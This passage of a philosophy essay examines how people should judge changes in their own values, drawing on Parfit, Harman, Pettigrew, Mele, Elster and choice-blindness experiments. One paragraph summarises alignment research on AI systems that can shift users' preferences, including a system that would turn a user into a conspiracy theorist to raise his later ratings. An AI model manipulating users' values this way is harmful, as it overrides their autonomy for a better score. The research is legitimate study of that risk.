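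But someone who thinks that a person's values make things valuable for her can treat the two cases differently. The altruist already has her present values, so she doesn't have to select them. If a man knows that he would have married someone else had he missed a certain train, that gives him no reason to love his wife less. Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* that arbitrary considerations tend to lose their normative force. Sobel replies that a person could be perfectly rational without preferring chocolate ice cream, but if he does prefer it, he has a reason to choose it. Sobel finds it coherent to think that a person's projects and commitments give him reasons in the same way.

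Sobel's reply supports present values more than idealised ones. It explains how a contingent preference can matter to the person who has it, but before her two summers the student has neither of the preferences she might acquire. So if there is no independent truth about value, knowing that her values could have been different weakens her present values less than divergence weakens her idealised ones.

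This has two limits. First, people's present values don't always give a single ranking either, since someone may order them differently from one day to the next. Second, the altruist's concern for strangers differs somewhat from the husband's love, because she believes that strangers matter whatever she feels about them. She therefore has more reason than he does to be troubled by learning that her upbringing produced her concern.

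### Advice without authority

Someone who accepts the argument from divergence can still consult her possible idealised selves as advisers. They may know things she doesn't, and she can choose how much weight to give their opinions, but none of them settles what she should value unless she lets it. On this view, working out what she values partly involves deciding, so she can't leave all of it to a hypothetical self.

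An ideal self would have to make such decisions too, which is one reason to accept this view. Suppose a woman should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed. She then becomes fully informed and asks what she should do. By this definition, she should do whatever she is going to do, which is no help if she hasn't decided. More information can't help either, because she already has all of it. She can perhaps avoid the circle by consulting her desires, which may arise without any decision, but if they conflict she will still have to decide between them.

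The advisory view goes further than the argument from divergence, because it denies that even convergence would give idealised values automatic authority. Suppose a kind man learns that every admissible route of reflection would make him cruel. This is alarming, but he can still refuse to become cruel and try to weaken the traits that would lead him there. A realist would add that he is right to refuse, because cruelty is bad. Someone who holds the advisory view can say only that the man rejects cruelty by standards he has made his own, and that another man who welcomed the news need not be mistaken.

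The kind man's choice is better than a coin toss, even if there is no further standard to judge it by. People toss coins when they don't mind which result they get, and he minds very much. He can also be wrong about many things, including what his standards require in a particular case.

A more serious difficulty is that a person has no neutral position from which to choose her advisers. Whether she trusts the self who reflected alone or the one who talked things over with friends may depend on her own history, just as Cohen's view of analytic truth depended on his. If so, her choice is no less contingent than the routes of reflection she is choosing between. She can accept this if she doesn't think values need a neutral starting point, but she shouldn't claim that choosing for herself has freed her from the influence of her past.

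### Betting on convergence

A person who thinks her routes of reflection are unlikely to converge might still think it prudent to defer to reflection. If they do converge, she could miss something important by keeping her present values. If they don't, no result is better than any other, so she loses nothing by deferring.

This wager makes sense for someone with no firm convictions on the matter, but someone who has convictions can lose them. If the altruist defers and becomes an egoist, she will stop sending money to people who need it. By her present values that is a loss, and it is no smaller because another route would have kept her generous. Her concern for strangers never depended on everyone who reflected agreeing with her. Convergence attracts people largely because they hope to end up with values that still seem worth living by after their best thinking, and she believes she already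 has some. So she has to weigh what she might gain by deferring against what she might lose.

Let p be the probability of convergence, G what she gains by deferring if there is convergence, and L what she loses by deferring if there isn't, all measured against keeping her present values. Deferring is the better bet if

p × G > (1 − p) × L.

Suppose p is 0.3 and G is 10. If L is 2, the expected gain is 3 and the expected loss is 1.4, so she should defer. If L is 6, the expected gain is still 3 but the expected loss is 4.2, so she shouldn't. The expected gain and loss are equal when L is about 4.3. L can be an average. If half of her routes would leave her convictions intact and the other half would result in a loss of 12, L is 6.

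The size of L depends on how much a person would care about her present values if she learned that people don't converge. Forethought reports that MacAskill would see much less at stake in that case, partly because he thinks his considered values would probably be closer to common sense and less concerned with the distant future. The wager may be a good one for someone like him. The altruist's L is large, because she would care just as much about famine victims if she learned that many people would never come to share her concern.

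Another reason the essay gives for focusing on the possibility of convergence is that people can probably do more good if it is real. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who has a billionth of the world's power and could increase it a hundredfold over her lifetime. If nobody else would come to share her values, this would move the future only about a millionth of the way towards what she could achieve with all the power. If people would converge, they think she could do more by helping humanity to survive or to make good use of the future. This may be a good reason to work on the assumption that people converge, but it doesn't follow that she should defer to reflection herself, since she could help other people to reflect well and still keep her own convictions.

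The altruist could also defer only in part, keeping her concern for strangers and letting reflection settle how much weight to give animals or future generations. She would have less to lose, but also less to gain, since she would miss the truth if it turned out to be egoism. Suppose this reduces L from 6 to 1 and G from 10 to 6. The expected gain is then 1.8 and the expected loss 0.7, so partial deference is better than keeping all her present values, which is better than deferring completely. But the sect member can make the same calculation and decide to reflect on everything except whether the founder was right.

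## Judging a change of values from before and from after

The altruist used her present values to work out what she might lose by deferring to reflection. The egoist she might become would count the money no longer going to strangers as money saved. When a change alters the standards by which a person judges it, she may disapprove of it beforehand but approve of it afterwards. This can also happen without ideal reflection, since people's values change as they grow older, take jobs and have children.

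### The Russian nobleman

The best-known example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates and wants to give the land to the peasants who work it. He has noticed that young socialists tend to lose their ideals, so he signs a document that will hand over the land automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. Years later, after losing his ideals, he asks her to revoke it.

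Pettigrew (2018) points out in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that a person who receives a promise can normally release whoever made it. A man who has promised to drive his sister to the airport needn't do so if she decides to take the train. If, as Parfit invites us to think, the wife ought to refuse her husband anyway, the older man must lack the power to release her. Parfit explains this by saying that, in an ethically important sense, he is no longer the man she made the promise to. He can't cancel it, just as one of her friends can't cancel a promise she made to another.

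The example shows that a person can foresee a change, condemn it and take precautions against it. But we may side with the young man mainly because we admire his ideals. Suppose instead that a young landowner fears he will grow soft and give away the family estate, and makes his wife promise to prevent it. At fifty, after years of talking to the peasants, he asks her to let him give it to them. Both husbands want their wives to break a promise they asked for when young, yet many people who think the first wife should keep her promise would want the second to break hers. If they are right, a set of values doesn't have authority merely because it came first.

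### Decisions that change the person who makes them

The nobleman's ideals fade without his choosing to lose them, but Edna Ullmann-Margalit was interested in people who bring such a change on themselves. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she thinks decision theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice, fits only ordinary, middle-sized decisions, just as Newtonian physics holds for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones.

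*Opting*, an earlier essay by Ullmann-Margalit on the same theme, lists four features of the largest personal decisions. The decision is likely to transform the person's beliefs and desires. She can't reverse it, or could do so only with prohibitive losses. She knows both facts when she decides. The option she rejects stays with her as a "shadow presence", against which she may measure the life she chose. The examples include Edward VIII giving up the throne for the woman he loved, and a gifted young person choosing between the piano and mathematics.

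To explain an action as a rational choice, we normally show that it was the best way to satisfy the person's desires, given her beliefs. When a decision changes her desires, there are two sets to consider, one from before the decision and one from after, and each may be internally consistent. Thinking harder may help her satisfy either set, but she still has to know which one to satisfy.

Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes opting, which is making such a decision, from converting. A convert feels that she has no alternative, and afterwards regards her old life as wrong or even wicked. The altruist is opting while the novel is still on the shelf, because she knows how it would change her and can choose not to read it. If she reads it, she will look back on her donations as a convert looks back on her old life.

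The altruist at least knows what she would come to value. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes a choice made without that knowledge, in which someone has a single, irreversible chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done so say that it is wonderful and that no human could understand what it is like. The experience would teach her something she can't learn in any other way, and it would change what she cares about. She therefore can't assign a value to being a vampire by imagining it, and her friends' enthusiasm is hard to interpret. If becoming a vampire makes people enjoy being vampires, they would all recommend it whether or not it was better than the life they gave up.

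Paul thinks that ordinary people face the same difficulty when they decide whether to have a child. Oxford University Press (2021) summarises her as concluding that there may be no satisfactory reasons for making such choices, at least on certain common assumptions, some of them from decision theory. One response is to drop the assumption that a person must predict how much she will like the result. She could choose parenthood because she wants to discover what it is like and who she would become, or decline because she doesn't. But her choice would then depend on her present values, in particular on how much she now values discovery.

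### Being glad afterwards

People often settle hard choices by asking which option they will be glad to have taken. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires*, examines the argument behind this habit, which we can set out as follows:

1. If a person makes a certain choice, she will later be glad that she made it.
2. Her later preference will be reasonable, and she will be in no worse a position to judge than she is now.
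3. If someone foresees such a preference, she should have it now.
4. So she should now prefer to make the choice, and should make it.

Harman rejects the third premise, which she calls "Reflection for Desires". Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a baby. She knows that if she does, she will love the child and won't wish she had waited. Harman thinks this later preference would be entirely reasonable, even if the mother admitted that her life would have gone much better if she had waited and had a different child. But what would make it reasonable is her love for a particular child. At fourteen she has no child to love, so she can't reasonably adopt the preference in advance.

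The premise owes some of its appeal to a similar principle about beliefs. If a person knows that she will reasonably believe something tomorrow, when she will be at least as well informed, it seems she should believe it today. Harman doesn't dispute this principle here, but she argues that preferences are different. Beliefs are supposed to be true, and the truth stays the same when the believer changes, but what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom a person loves and who she has become.

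Harman's other main case is more controversial. The parents of a deaf baby are deciding whether to give him a cochlear implant. If they don't, he will probably grow up to be a happy deaf adult whose deafness has shaped his character and friendships, and they will be glad of their choice because they love him as he is. Harman thinks they should choose the implant, since she believes deafness closes off more than it offers. But her objection to the argument rests only on the weaker claim that their future gladness doesn't oblige them to refuse the implant.

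A simpler objection seems to be that the girl will be glad whatever she does. If she waits, she will love the child she has in her twenties and won't wish she had had a different one at fourteen. So by the same argument, she should both have a baby now and wait. Harman agrees this shows that something is wrong with the argument, but it doesn't show what. Someone could still conclude that both options are reasonable, and Harman thinks that having a baby at fourteen is not.

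The girl also can't simply choose whichever option would make her more glad. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and a career and can only just manage both. Mary shouldn't have a fifth child, because it would leave the whole family considerably worse off. Yet she would be intensely glad if she had one, since she wouldn't be able to bear the thought of that child not existing, and only mildly glad if she didn't, since people rarely feel as strongly about a prudent choice as about someone they love.

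### When later approval is evidence

Harman nevertheless thinks it is often sensible to ask what one will be glad to have done. She once had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film, and saw that she would be glad to have worked. She would be glad because working was the better choice, so her future gladness was a good sign that it was better, though not what made it better.

Later gladness about a change stops being a good sign if it would have some other source. Harman mentions gladness that is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, comes from love for someone, or comes from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The last applies to the altruist. Once the novel had made her an egoist, she would be glad she had read it partly because she could no longer identify with a woman who gives her money away. Pettigrew reports that Paul and Cass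 Sunstein raised a similar worry about nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any. They worried that someone may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed her values.

In many cases, a person approves of a change partly because it gave her things she already wanted and partly because it gave her new values. Harman considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She doesn't mind being what others would call lazy, and she likes her tendency to challenge authority, but the army would make her tough and respectful, and she would come to value those traits. She thinks that this gives her no reason to join, though she admits that the mistake in thinking it does is less obvious here than in other cases. If, after a year in the army, she says that she sleeps better and her back no longer hurts, her earlier self has reason to listen, because she already wants both of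 those things. But if she says only that obedience is admirable, she may just be expressing a value the army gave her.

A person can ask how her later self would defend the change, and whether that defence would count as a reason for her now. This test distinguishes a later self who has learned something from one who merely approves of her new values, but it favours the person's present values. A military recruit, for example, may have discovered something admirable in obedience that she would have dismissed as a civilian because she couldn't yet see it.

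### One choice judged in three ways

When a person can't rely on her later approval, she can judge a choice by her present values, her later ones, or a combination of the two. Pettigrew defends a combination. In one of his examples, Aneri has to choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values some freedom in how she works, and the police would give her very little. But she has read that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and she expects that police training would teach her to value conformity. On Pettigrew's numbers, her past, present and future selves would value each career as follows.

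| Career | Past self | Present self | Future self in that career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation | 6 | 6 | 6 |

By her present values, she should choose conservation, by 6 to 2. By the values she would have later, she should choose the police, by 18 to 6. To combine them, let w be the weight she gives to her future self, with the rest going to her past and present selves. Conservation scores 6 whatever the weight, and the police score

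2(1 − w) + 18w = 2 + 16w.

Joining the police scores more than 6 if w, the weight she gives her future self, is more than 1/4. If she weights all three selves equally, it scores about 7.3, so she should join. If w is 0.2, it scores 5.2, so she shouldn't.

Judging by present values is the simplest method, but it can neglect the person who has to live with the choice. A boy of fifteen may not care whether he has teeth at sixty. Parfit argued that subjectivists can't explain why reasons a person will have later should count now. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit is partly right, because future reasons do sometimes have authority over what someone decides today. A defender of present values can reply that most people already care how their lives will go, and so have some concern for their future teeth. This reply doesn't help with the boy, who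 has no such concern.

Anyone who judges by later values has to decide which later values to use. Aneri would probably think she had chosen the better career if she became a police officer, but she would probably think the same if she became a conservation officer. Policing ranks higher only because 18 is more than 6, and these figures come from two different possible selves. If police training merely made her rate everything more generously, her 18 might mean no more than a conservation officer's 5. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to putting different selves on one scale, and his own method needs such a scale too.

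Pettigrew compares a person to a corporation whose members are her selves at different times. The self making a decision acts as chief executive and decides for them all. She may give more weight to selves who share more of her memories, beliefs and values, and to past selves whose sacrifices have benefited her. This explains why Aneri might give her future self less than equal weight.

Pettigrew also thinks Harman is too lenient about "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning, because it makes the wrong comparison. He imagines a choice between two menus. With the first, he takes a pill that makes him love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then gets the sorbet. With the second, he takes a pill that makes him hate both, the sorbet slightly more, and then gets the ice cream. He would wish he'd had the other dessert after the first menu but not after the second. But he should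 choose the first, because he would love what he was eating. He thinks the choice should depend on how much each future self would value what it gets, not on what it would think of the alternative.

This seems right for desserts, but Mary's case is harder for Pettigrew. Suppose love for a fifth child would make her value her life more than she would have valued it with four. If she gave her future self enough weight, his sum would favour having the child, however much worse off the family would be by her present standards. To prevent this, Pettigrew suggests giving less weight to future selves whose relevant values are further from one's present ones. Suppose a police career would make Aneri so fond of conformity that she valued it at 34. With fixed weights, her future self would need a weight of only 1/8 to prevail. If the weight falls as her values move further from her present ones, extreme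 values alone won't be enough for her future self to prevail.

But distance measures how much a person would change, whether or not the change is for the better. The young landowner who might become generous would change as much as the young socialist who might become conventional. If both discount distant selves, the landowner will largely ignore a future self who has learned something from the peasants.

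### Whether a later self has any special claim

Pettigrew, like anyone who defers to their own later values, assumes that a person's future self has a claim on them that a stranger doesn't. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, gives a reason to doubt this. He compares Frank, a physicist who changes his mind about quantum mechanics several times a day without any new evidence, with a conference of physicists who hold as many different views. Hedden thinks the physicists can reasonably disagree only because they have different evidence. If they all had the same evidence, as Frank does throughout the day, they should agree too. On this view, we can explain why Frank is irrational without the natural assumption that a person ought to agree with himself.

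Hedden concludes that what a person should think at a given time depends only on her state of mind at that time. Her beliefs about her own past or future attitudes matter only in the way that her beliefs about other people's attitudes do. In one of his arguments, a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and builds exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is her, but we can work out what each copy should believe from its evidence without first deciding who it is.

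Hedden argues for this only about beliefs and leaves preferences to other work. If it holds for values too, the altruist should treat her future egoistic self like any other reader of the novel. She can ask what her future self knows, but needn't defer to her just because they are the same person. Likewise, the young socialist has no special authority over the older man he becomes, who isn't irrational merely because he has changed.

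One worry about this view is that someone could take up a new cause every week and achieve nothing all year without making a mistake at any point. Hedden answers a similar worry about beliefs by arguing that people who respond properly to their evidence at each moment will mostly remain consistent over time, because they keep most of their evidence. A realist could say something similar about values, but an anti-realist can't appeal to such evidence to explain why a person's values would stay steady.

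### Changing desires to fit the world

If later satisfaction counts in favour of a choice, a person can gain by changing her desires as well as by getting what she already wants. Parfit imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug and giving him ample supplies of it. Every morning he will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and will satisfy it at once. If satisfying strong desires is what makes a life go well, his life has improved.

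Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* takes this further with a "preference adjustment machine", which deletes every desire the world doesn't satisfy and creates strong desires for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the user will passionately want it to be even. She may have a second-order desire that nobody tamper with her desires, but the machine can remove that one first.

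Zinke doesn't think it is always wrong to change someone's desires. If a teenager longs to be a pop star but can't sing, her parents may do well to interest her in painting. Zinke considers the rule that we should satisfy people's existing desires where possible, and change those desires only where it isn't. This rule gives sensible answers about the teenager and the machine. But Zinke can't see how to justify it if satisfaction is all that matters, and she suspects that its appeal comes from a concern for autonomy.

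Pettigrew calls this kind of worry the Stoic objection, and we can use Aneri's numbers to show how serious it is. Suppose someone can either make her society less oppressive or train herself to approve of it as it is. Reform would be worth 6 to each of her past, present and future selves. Leaving society as it is would be worth 2 to each of her past and present selves, but 18 to the future self who approved of it. If all three selves count equally, she should train herself to approve of the oppression. Pettigrew finds this intolerable, which is one of his reasons for giving distant selves less weight. He also considers giving no weight to selves with impermissible values. But that would require knowing which values are impermissible, and the person's present and future selves disagree about that.

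Idealisation doesn't remove the problem either. *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (Dorsey 2018) points out that a pill could change what a person would want under ideal conditions as well as what she wants now. Dorsey thinks a theory based on preferences can still avoid treating the pill as equivalent to achieving one's aims. In his example, Faith takes a pill to change her preferences instead of becoming an astronaut. He thinks taking the pill was neither prudent nor imprudent, but failing to become an astronaut was imprudent.

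MacIntosh (1992) argues that a person can have good reason to adopt a new preference because having it would advance the preferences she already has. For example, a lonely man may have reason to become fond of football if people in his town make friends through it. This is much less alarming than Zinke's machine, because the man's present desire for friends gives him a reason to change, whereas Aneri's present values give her no reason to learn to love conformity.

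Designers of AI systems face the same choice between standpoints when a system can influence what its users want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person's preferences as a reward function, which scores each thing the system does and can change as a result. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would score this at −100 at first, but at 100 each time once it had made him a conspiracy theorist. If the system maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at the time, it will convert him whenever it has more than two steps to work with. If it uses only his initial scores, it won't convert him, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist it will show him conspiracy theories for ever. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count, and found that all of them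 either risked undesirable influence or were so cautious that the system would often do nothing. They also point out that the influence can seem welcome in a different example with the same numbers, so the numbers alone may not be enough to determine which standpoint is right.

### Acting on a value one only partly grasps

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) argues that people often acquire new values gradually and partly through their own efforts, rather than in a single leap. For example, a student might take a course in classical music because she suspects that there is something in it that she can't yet hear. She is often bored, so she can't have a music lover's reasons for listening. But she isn't taking the course only for the grade, and she would feel that she had failed if she passed the exam and still couldn't hear it.

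Callard calls the student's reason "proleptic", meaning it anticipates a better one. The student has some idea of what is good about the music, knows that her idea is inadequate, and acts on it in the hope of replacing it. This distinguishes aspiration from ambition, in which a person pursues something whose value she thinks she already understands, such as wealth or fame. The student treats her boredom as something to overcome and measures herself against the listener she is trying to become. For Callard, the later self therefore has a kind of authority over the earlier one, even before the later self exists.

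If this is right, the standpoints before and after a change needn't be opposed, because the student's present values already include the wish to improve on them. A person who consults her present values also needn't dismiss whatever she can't yet appreciate. The civilian who glimpses something admirable in a soldier's discipline has a reason to find out more, even if she can't say what she admires. Parenthood may often work like this too. Someone who spends years looking after her nieces and imagining a child of her own doesn't choose parenthood as blindly as Paul's vampire case suggests.

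But this helps only people who want to change. The altruist sees nothing in egoism that she would like to understand better, and the young socialist doesn't aspire to become a contented landlord. They would still condemn the change by their old values and approve of it by their new ones. Some welcome changes are also too sudden for anyone to aspire to them, as when an unplanned child or a serious illness alters what a person cares about within weeks.

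Aspiration also requires something to grasp. A novice in a sect may sense that the founder's books contain a wisdom he can't yet follow, and feel after each month of study that he understands a little more. His experience may be much like the music student's. A realist can say that the music student is getting closer to something valuable and the novice isn't. An anti-realist has to explain the difference in another way, perhaps by whether their teachers allow them to doubt. And a student who gives up after a year of concerts may not know whether she missed something in the music or expected too much of it.

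## Value changes that bypass reasoning

We could try to distinguish the music student from the sect's novice by how their values change, without first deciding whether the music or the founder's books deserve appreciation. The student can ask her teacher what is good about a quartet, listen again and disagree. If the sect keeps the novice awake until he agrees with the founder, it bypasses his capacity to assess reasons, and his agreement has little to do with what the books say.

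### Ann and Beth

In *Autonomous Agents*, Mele (1995) describes two equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth works less because she cares about many things more than philosophy and, after years of thought, approves of living that way. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive. He then has brainwashers give Beth the same values overnight, without telling her, and remove any values that compete with them. She wakes up eager to get to her office, and when she reflects on her new priorities, she approves of them as fully as Ann does.

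1. Ann and Beth are now alike in every present psychological respect that could make their values their own.
2. Ann's values are her own.
3. Beth's new values are not her own, at least on the first morning.
4. So whether a person's values are her own depends partly on how she came to have them.

Mele defends a similar conclusion about moral responsibility in *Manipulated Agents* (2019). Two people who are very similar now may do the same kind of thing, yet only one may be responsible for it, because they became the way they are through different histories.

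This matters for idealised reflection because reflection starts from the values a person already has. Someone who defers to her idealised values may claim that she is being loyal to her present outlook. But if Beth starts reflecting the morning after the brainwashers' visit, she will be loyal to an outlook that the dean chose for her.

Mele is mainly concerned with values too entrenched for the person to give up. If the brainwashers had given Beth only a taste for early mornings, which she could drop after a week, she would still have some control over whether to keep it.

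### Frankfurt's reply

Harry Frankfurt held that a desire is a person's own if she wants it to move her, whatever its origins. In "Three Concepts of Free Action" (1975), he argued that if someone identifies with what moves her, it does not matter what caused her to identify with it. He later accepted that a manipulator could give a person a new character and that she would then be responsible for acting on it, reasoning that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us anyway.

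Ann didn't choose the parents who praised her for good marks, or the teacher who first lent her Plato. A defender of the historical view can reply that these people influenced Ann without overriding her. She could have found Plato dull or argued with her teacher. Beth had reasons for living as she did, but the brainwashers ended that way of life without answering any of those reasons.

Frankfurt's supporters can also say that we are really reacting to the dean's behaviour. To test this, suppose that a small stroke, rather than the dean, changed Beth's values in exactly the same way. Many people will now be less sure that her love of philosophy isn't her own, so part of their first reaction was probably anger at the dean. But the change is still odd, because Beth has dropped everything she used to care about without finding fault with any of it.

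A second variation is harder for Frankfurt. The dean repents the next day and sends the team back to restore Beth's old values. She would refuse if he asked her, because she now loves her work. Both visits bypass her reasoning, and after each she approves of the values she has. If only present structure matters, the second visit is just another replacement. On the historical view, it gives Beth back values she had worked out for herself, which is why most of us would be relieved. We would feel differently if the dean waited thirty years. By then Beth would have written books, made friends and had many chances to change her mind, and the philosopher's life would have become hers in much the way Ann's did. So if history matters, what happens after the manipulation matters too, and there may be no particular day on which the new values become Beth's own.

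### Adults without a past

If a freak of nature created a woman this morning who was exactly like Ann, she would love philosophy and falsely remember studying it for years. A strict historical view, on which a value is a person's own only if she has had a chance to assess it, implies that none of this woman's values are her own. That seems harsh, since they are the only values she has, and they don't belong to anyone else.

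On a milder historical view, the only values that are not a person's own are those she acquired through a process that overrode a capacity she already had. The new woman had no earlier capacity to override, so her values are her own, while Beth's are not. But suppose the dean's team had changed Beth so thoroughly that she no longer existed, and a new person woke up in her bed. On this view, the newcomer's values would be her own, so the dean could avoid giving anyone alien values by doing more damage. Defenders can accept this and add that he would then have killed Beth, which is worse. Whether someone's values are her own is therefore a separate question from whether anyone should have made the change.

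Ordinary upbringing poses a similar problem for the strict view. A four-year-old learns to share her toys because her father is pleased when she does, long before she can weigh reasons for generosity. If her early values aren't her own, it is hard to see how any later ones could be, since she will use the early ones to judge them. People also get much of their capacity to choose a way of life from the society that raises them. Someone who grew up alone would spend her days meeting her needs and would have hardly any ways of life to choose between.

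The milder view explains why an upbringing like this is unobjectionable, but it also seems to excuse parents in the sect who teach their daughter from infancy to fear doubt. They never override her capacity to assess reasons, because they make sure that she doesn't develop much of one. A defender of the view could treat stunting that capacity as objectionable too, or could follow John Christman in asking whether the daughter would object to her upbringing if she understood it. Frankfurt's view is less helpful here, because if the daughter wholeheartedly approves of her fear of doubt, it is as much her own as the other child's generosity is his or hers.

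Once Beth learns from the brainwashers' invoice that they changed her values, she can't trust those values merely because she finds them convincing, much as Cohen couldn't trust his view of analytic truth on that basis. If there is no independent truth about how to live, this discovery gives her a reason to reconsider her values only if she cares how she came by them, and the brainwashers could have removed that concern too.

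### Sour grapes

A change can also bypass reasoning when nobody intends it. The social theorist Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if it has shrunk to fit what is available without the person noticing. Suppose a clerk at a firm that never promotes women once hoped to become a manager, but after ten years she thinks management is for self-important people. She believes she now understands what the job is really like, but she would still want it if the firm had been willing to promote her.

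Elster saw this as a problem for utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. The clerk has the job she wants, so by that standard the firm has done her no harm. She resembles a user of Zinke's preference adjustment machine, except that her wants changed without a machine.

Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from deliberate changes of character, such as those the Stoics recommended. A runner who ruins her knee might decide to take up swimming and try to love it. She knows what she is doing and why, and can admit that she misses running. He thinks that people who plan such a change tend to raise their opinion of what they can have, while people whose preferences adapt unnoticed tend to lower their opinion of what they can't.

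People can also give up an ambition because they have learned something. A second clerk spends six months as acting manager, hates the meetings and no longer wants the job. Elster suggests that we can often tell learning from adaptive preference by making the option available again. If the firm starts promoting women, the first clerk may find that she wants to be a manager after all, while the second will not. The test can miss adaptive preferences that have become settled. By the age of sixty, the first clerk may have arranged her life around free evenings and may turn down the promotion, although her preference began as sour grapes.

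An adaptive preference needn't involve any mistake. A man who goes blind may find after some years that he cares more about music and conversation than he expected, without having planned it. If he also insists that sight is overrated, he is probably fooling himself, but his love of music doesn't depend on that belief. The fox has a false belief about how the grapes taste, and the first clerk may have one about what managers are like. Idealised reflection would correct both beliefs, and their wants might then return. If a want has adapted without any false belief, more information gives the person no reason to reject it, so the only possible objection is to the process that changed it.

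### Influences that would work with any content

One proposed test for whether an influence bypasses reasoning is whether it would have worked whatever its content. A hypnotist who gives a man a love of opera could as easily have given him a love of darts, so nothing about opera explains the man's new love. By this test, the dean's brainwashers also bypassed Beth's reasoning, because they could have made her devote her life to golf.

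Some attachments that few people would want to give up also fail the test. A woman who loves the fishing port where she grew up would probably have loved a mining town if her parents had lived in one. A defender of the test might reply that she would not have loved just any town. If the people in the port had been cruel to her, she would have longed to leave, so her love does respond to something about the place. This is plausible, but the result then depends on how widely we vary the content. Her love is independent of content if we compare a port with a mining town, but not if we compare a kind town with a cruel one. A hypnotist could make her love any of these towns. So the test can distinguish hypnosis from upbringing if we say which differences between towns ought to matter, which requires some view of what makes a town worth loving.

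Pleasure raises the same difficulty. A machine might produce such intense bliss that regular users come to regard time in it as the highest good. It would work through the same kind of reward in the brain as travel, good food and falling in love, only more strongly. Since pleasure can attach people to almost anything, the test seems to disqualify the value these users place on the machine. But it would then also disqualify someone's love of Lisbon if she acquired it on a very happy holiday.

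The test misses influences that manipulate people through their content. A swindler might write to a widow, posing as an old army friend of her husband's. The letter works because it mentions his regiment and his nickname, and she would have thrown away a letter about something else. The altruist's novel may be similar. Its author might fail to convert any readers to stamp collecting, so the novel would pass the test even if it were manipulative.

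### Medication for depression

Some changes that bypass reasoning seem entirely welcome. Suppose a man who has been depressed for a year no longer sees any point in his garden or his daughter's football matches, and nobody can persuade him otherwise. Two months after he starts taking an antidepressant, he is enthusiastic about the matches again. The drug gave him no reason to care about football, and it would have revived an interest in chess just as well, so the change also fails the content test. Yet few people would tell him to distrust his enthusiasm.

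His consent explains part of this, but probably not all. If he had been too ill to agree and a hospital had treated him anyway, his renewed love for his daughter would be just as much his own. It seems more important that the drug brought back values he had held before, though this doesn't cover every case either. In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the psychiatrist Peter Kramer describes a patient he calls Tess, who had been unhappy for most of her life. On the drug she became confident and sociable. When she stopped taking it and her old feelings returned, she told him that she wasn't herself, even though she had known that confident, sociable self only on medication.

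A better explanation may be that depression damages the capacity to respond to reasons, and that treatment can restore it. While the man was ill, good news and bad news left him equally flat, so he couldn't have fairly judged whether his daughter's matches were worth caring about. We can check for this damage without deciding what he ought to value, by asking whether he follows a conversation, carries out his own plans and reacts differently to different things. A drug that turned the altruist into an egoist would leave all these abilities unchanged, so nobody could defend it as restoring them.

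The explanation is compatible with people seeing something true while they are ill. Suppose a banker becomes depressed, decides that his work is worthless, recovers on medication and returns happily to the bank. His recovery doesn't show that he was wrong about the work, but it puts him in a better position to think about it, as long as the drug hasn't made him too cheerful to take the question seriously.

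### Defending an opinion one never held

In all these cases we have assumed that someone could tell whether a person reasoned her way to a value, but the person herself may not know. Researchers at Lund University have studied choice blindness, in which people are told they made a choice they didn't make, fail to notice the error, and give reasons for the choice.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated current issues, such as government surveillance of email. When participants turned the page, a lightly glued slip of paper came away and stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing statements with the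 opposite meaning next to their original ratings. The researchers then asked participants to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed in this way.

Participants corrected only 47% of these reversals, even counting those who claimed afterwards to have sensed that something was wrong. Of the 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal. Three raters, who judged the transcripts without knowing the original answers, agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once. People with the strongest opinions, who had chosen 1 or 9, missed fewer reversals but still missed 31%. Those who said they held strong moral views in general did no better than anyone else.

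Hall and his colleagues couldn't find out whether the new opinions would have lasted, because they told participants about the trick straight afterwards. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, postponed the explanation by a week. In two experiments, participants used a tablet to rate their agreement with political proposals from 0 to 100. The tablet then moved two answers across the midpoint. Half the participants only confirmed the answers they saw, and the other half also gave reasons for them. Everyone rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more about a week later.

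People left about half of the altered answers uncorrected. In 41% of these cases in the first experiment and 47% in the second, the person's answer a week later was still on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original view. For answers the tablet had not altered, the figures were 12% and 17%. People who left an altered answer uncorrected had already been less sure of their views, so this comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer, because the researchers chose at random which to alter. By that comparison, the extra shift was about 12 or 13 points on the same day and 5 to 7 points after a week.

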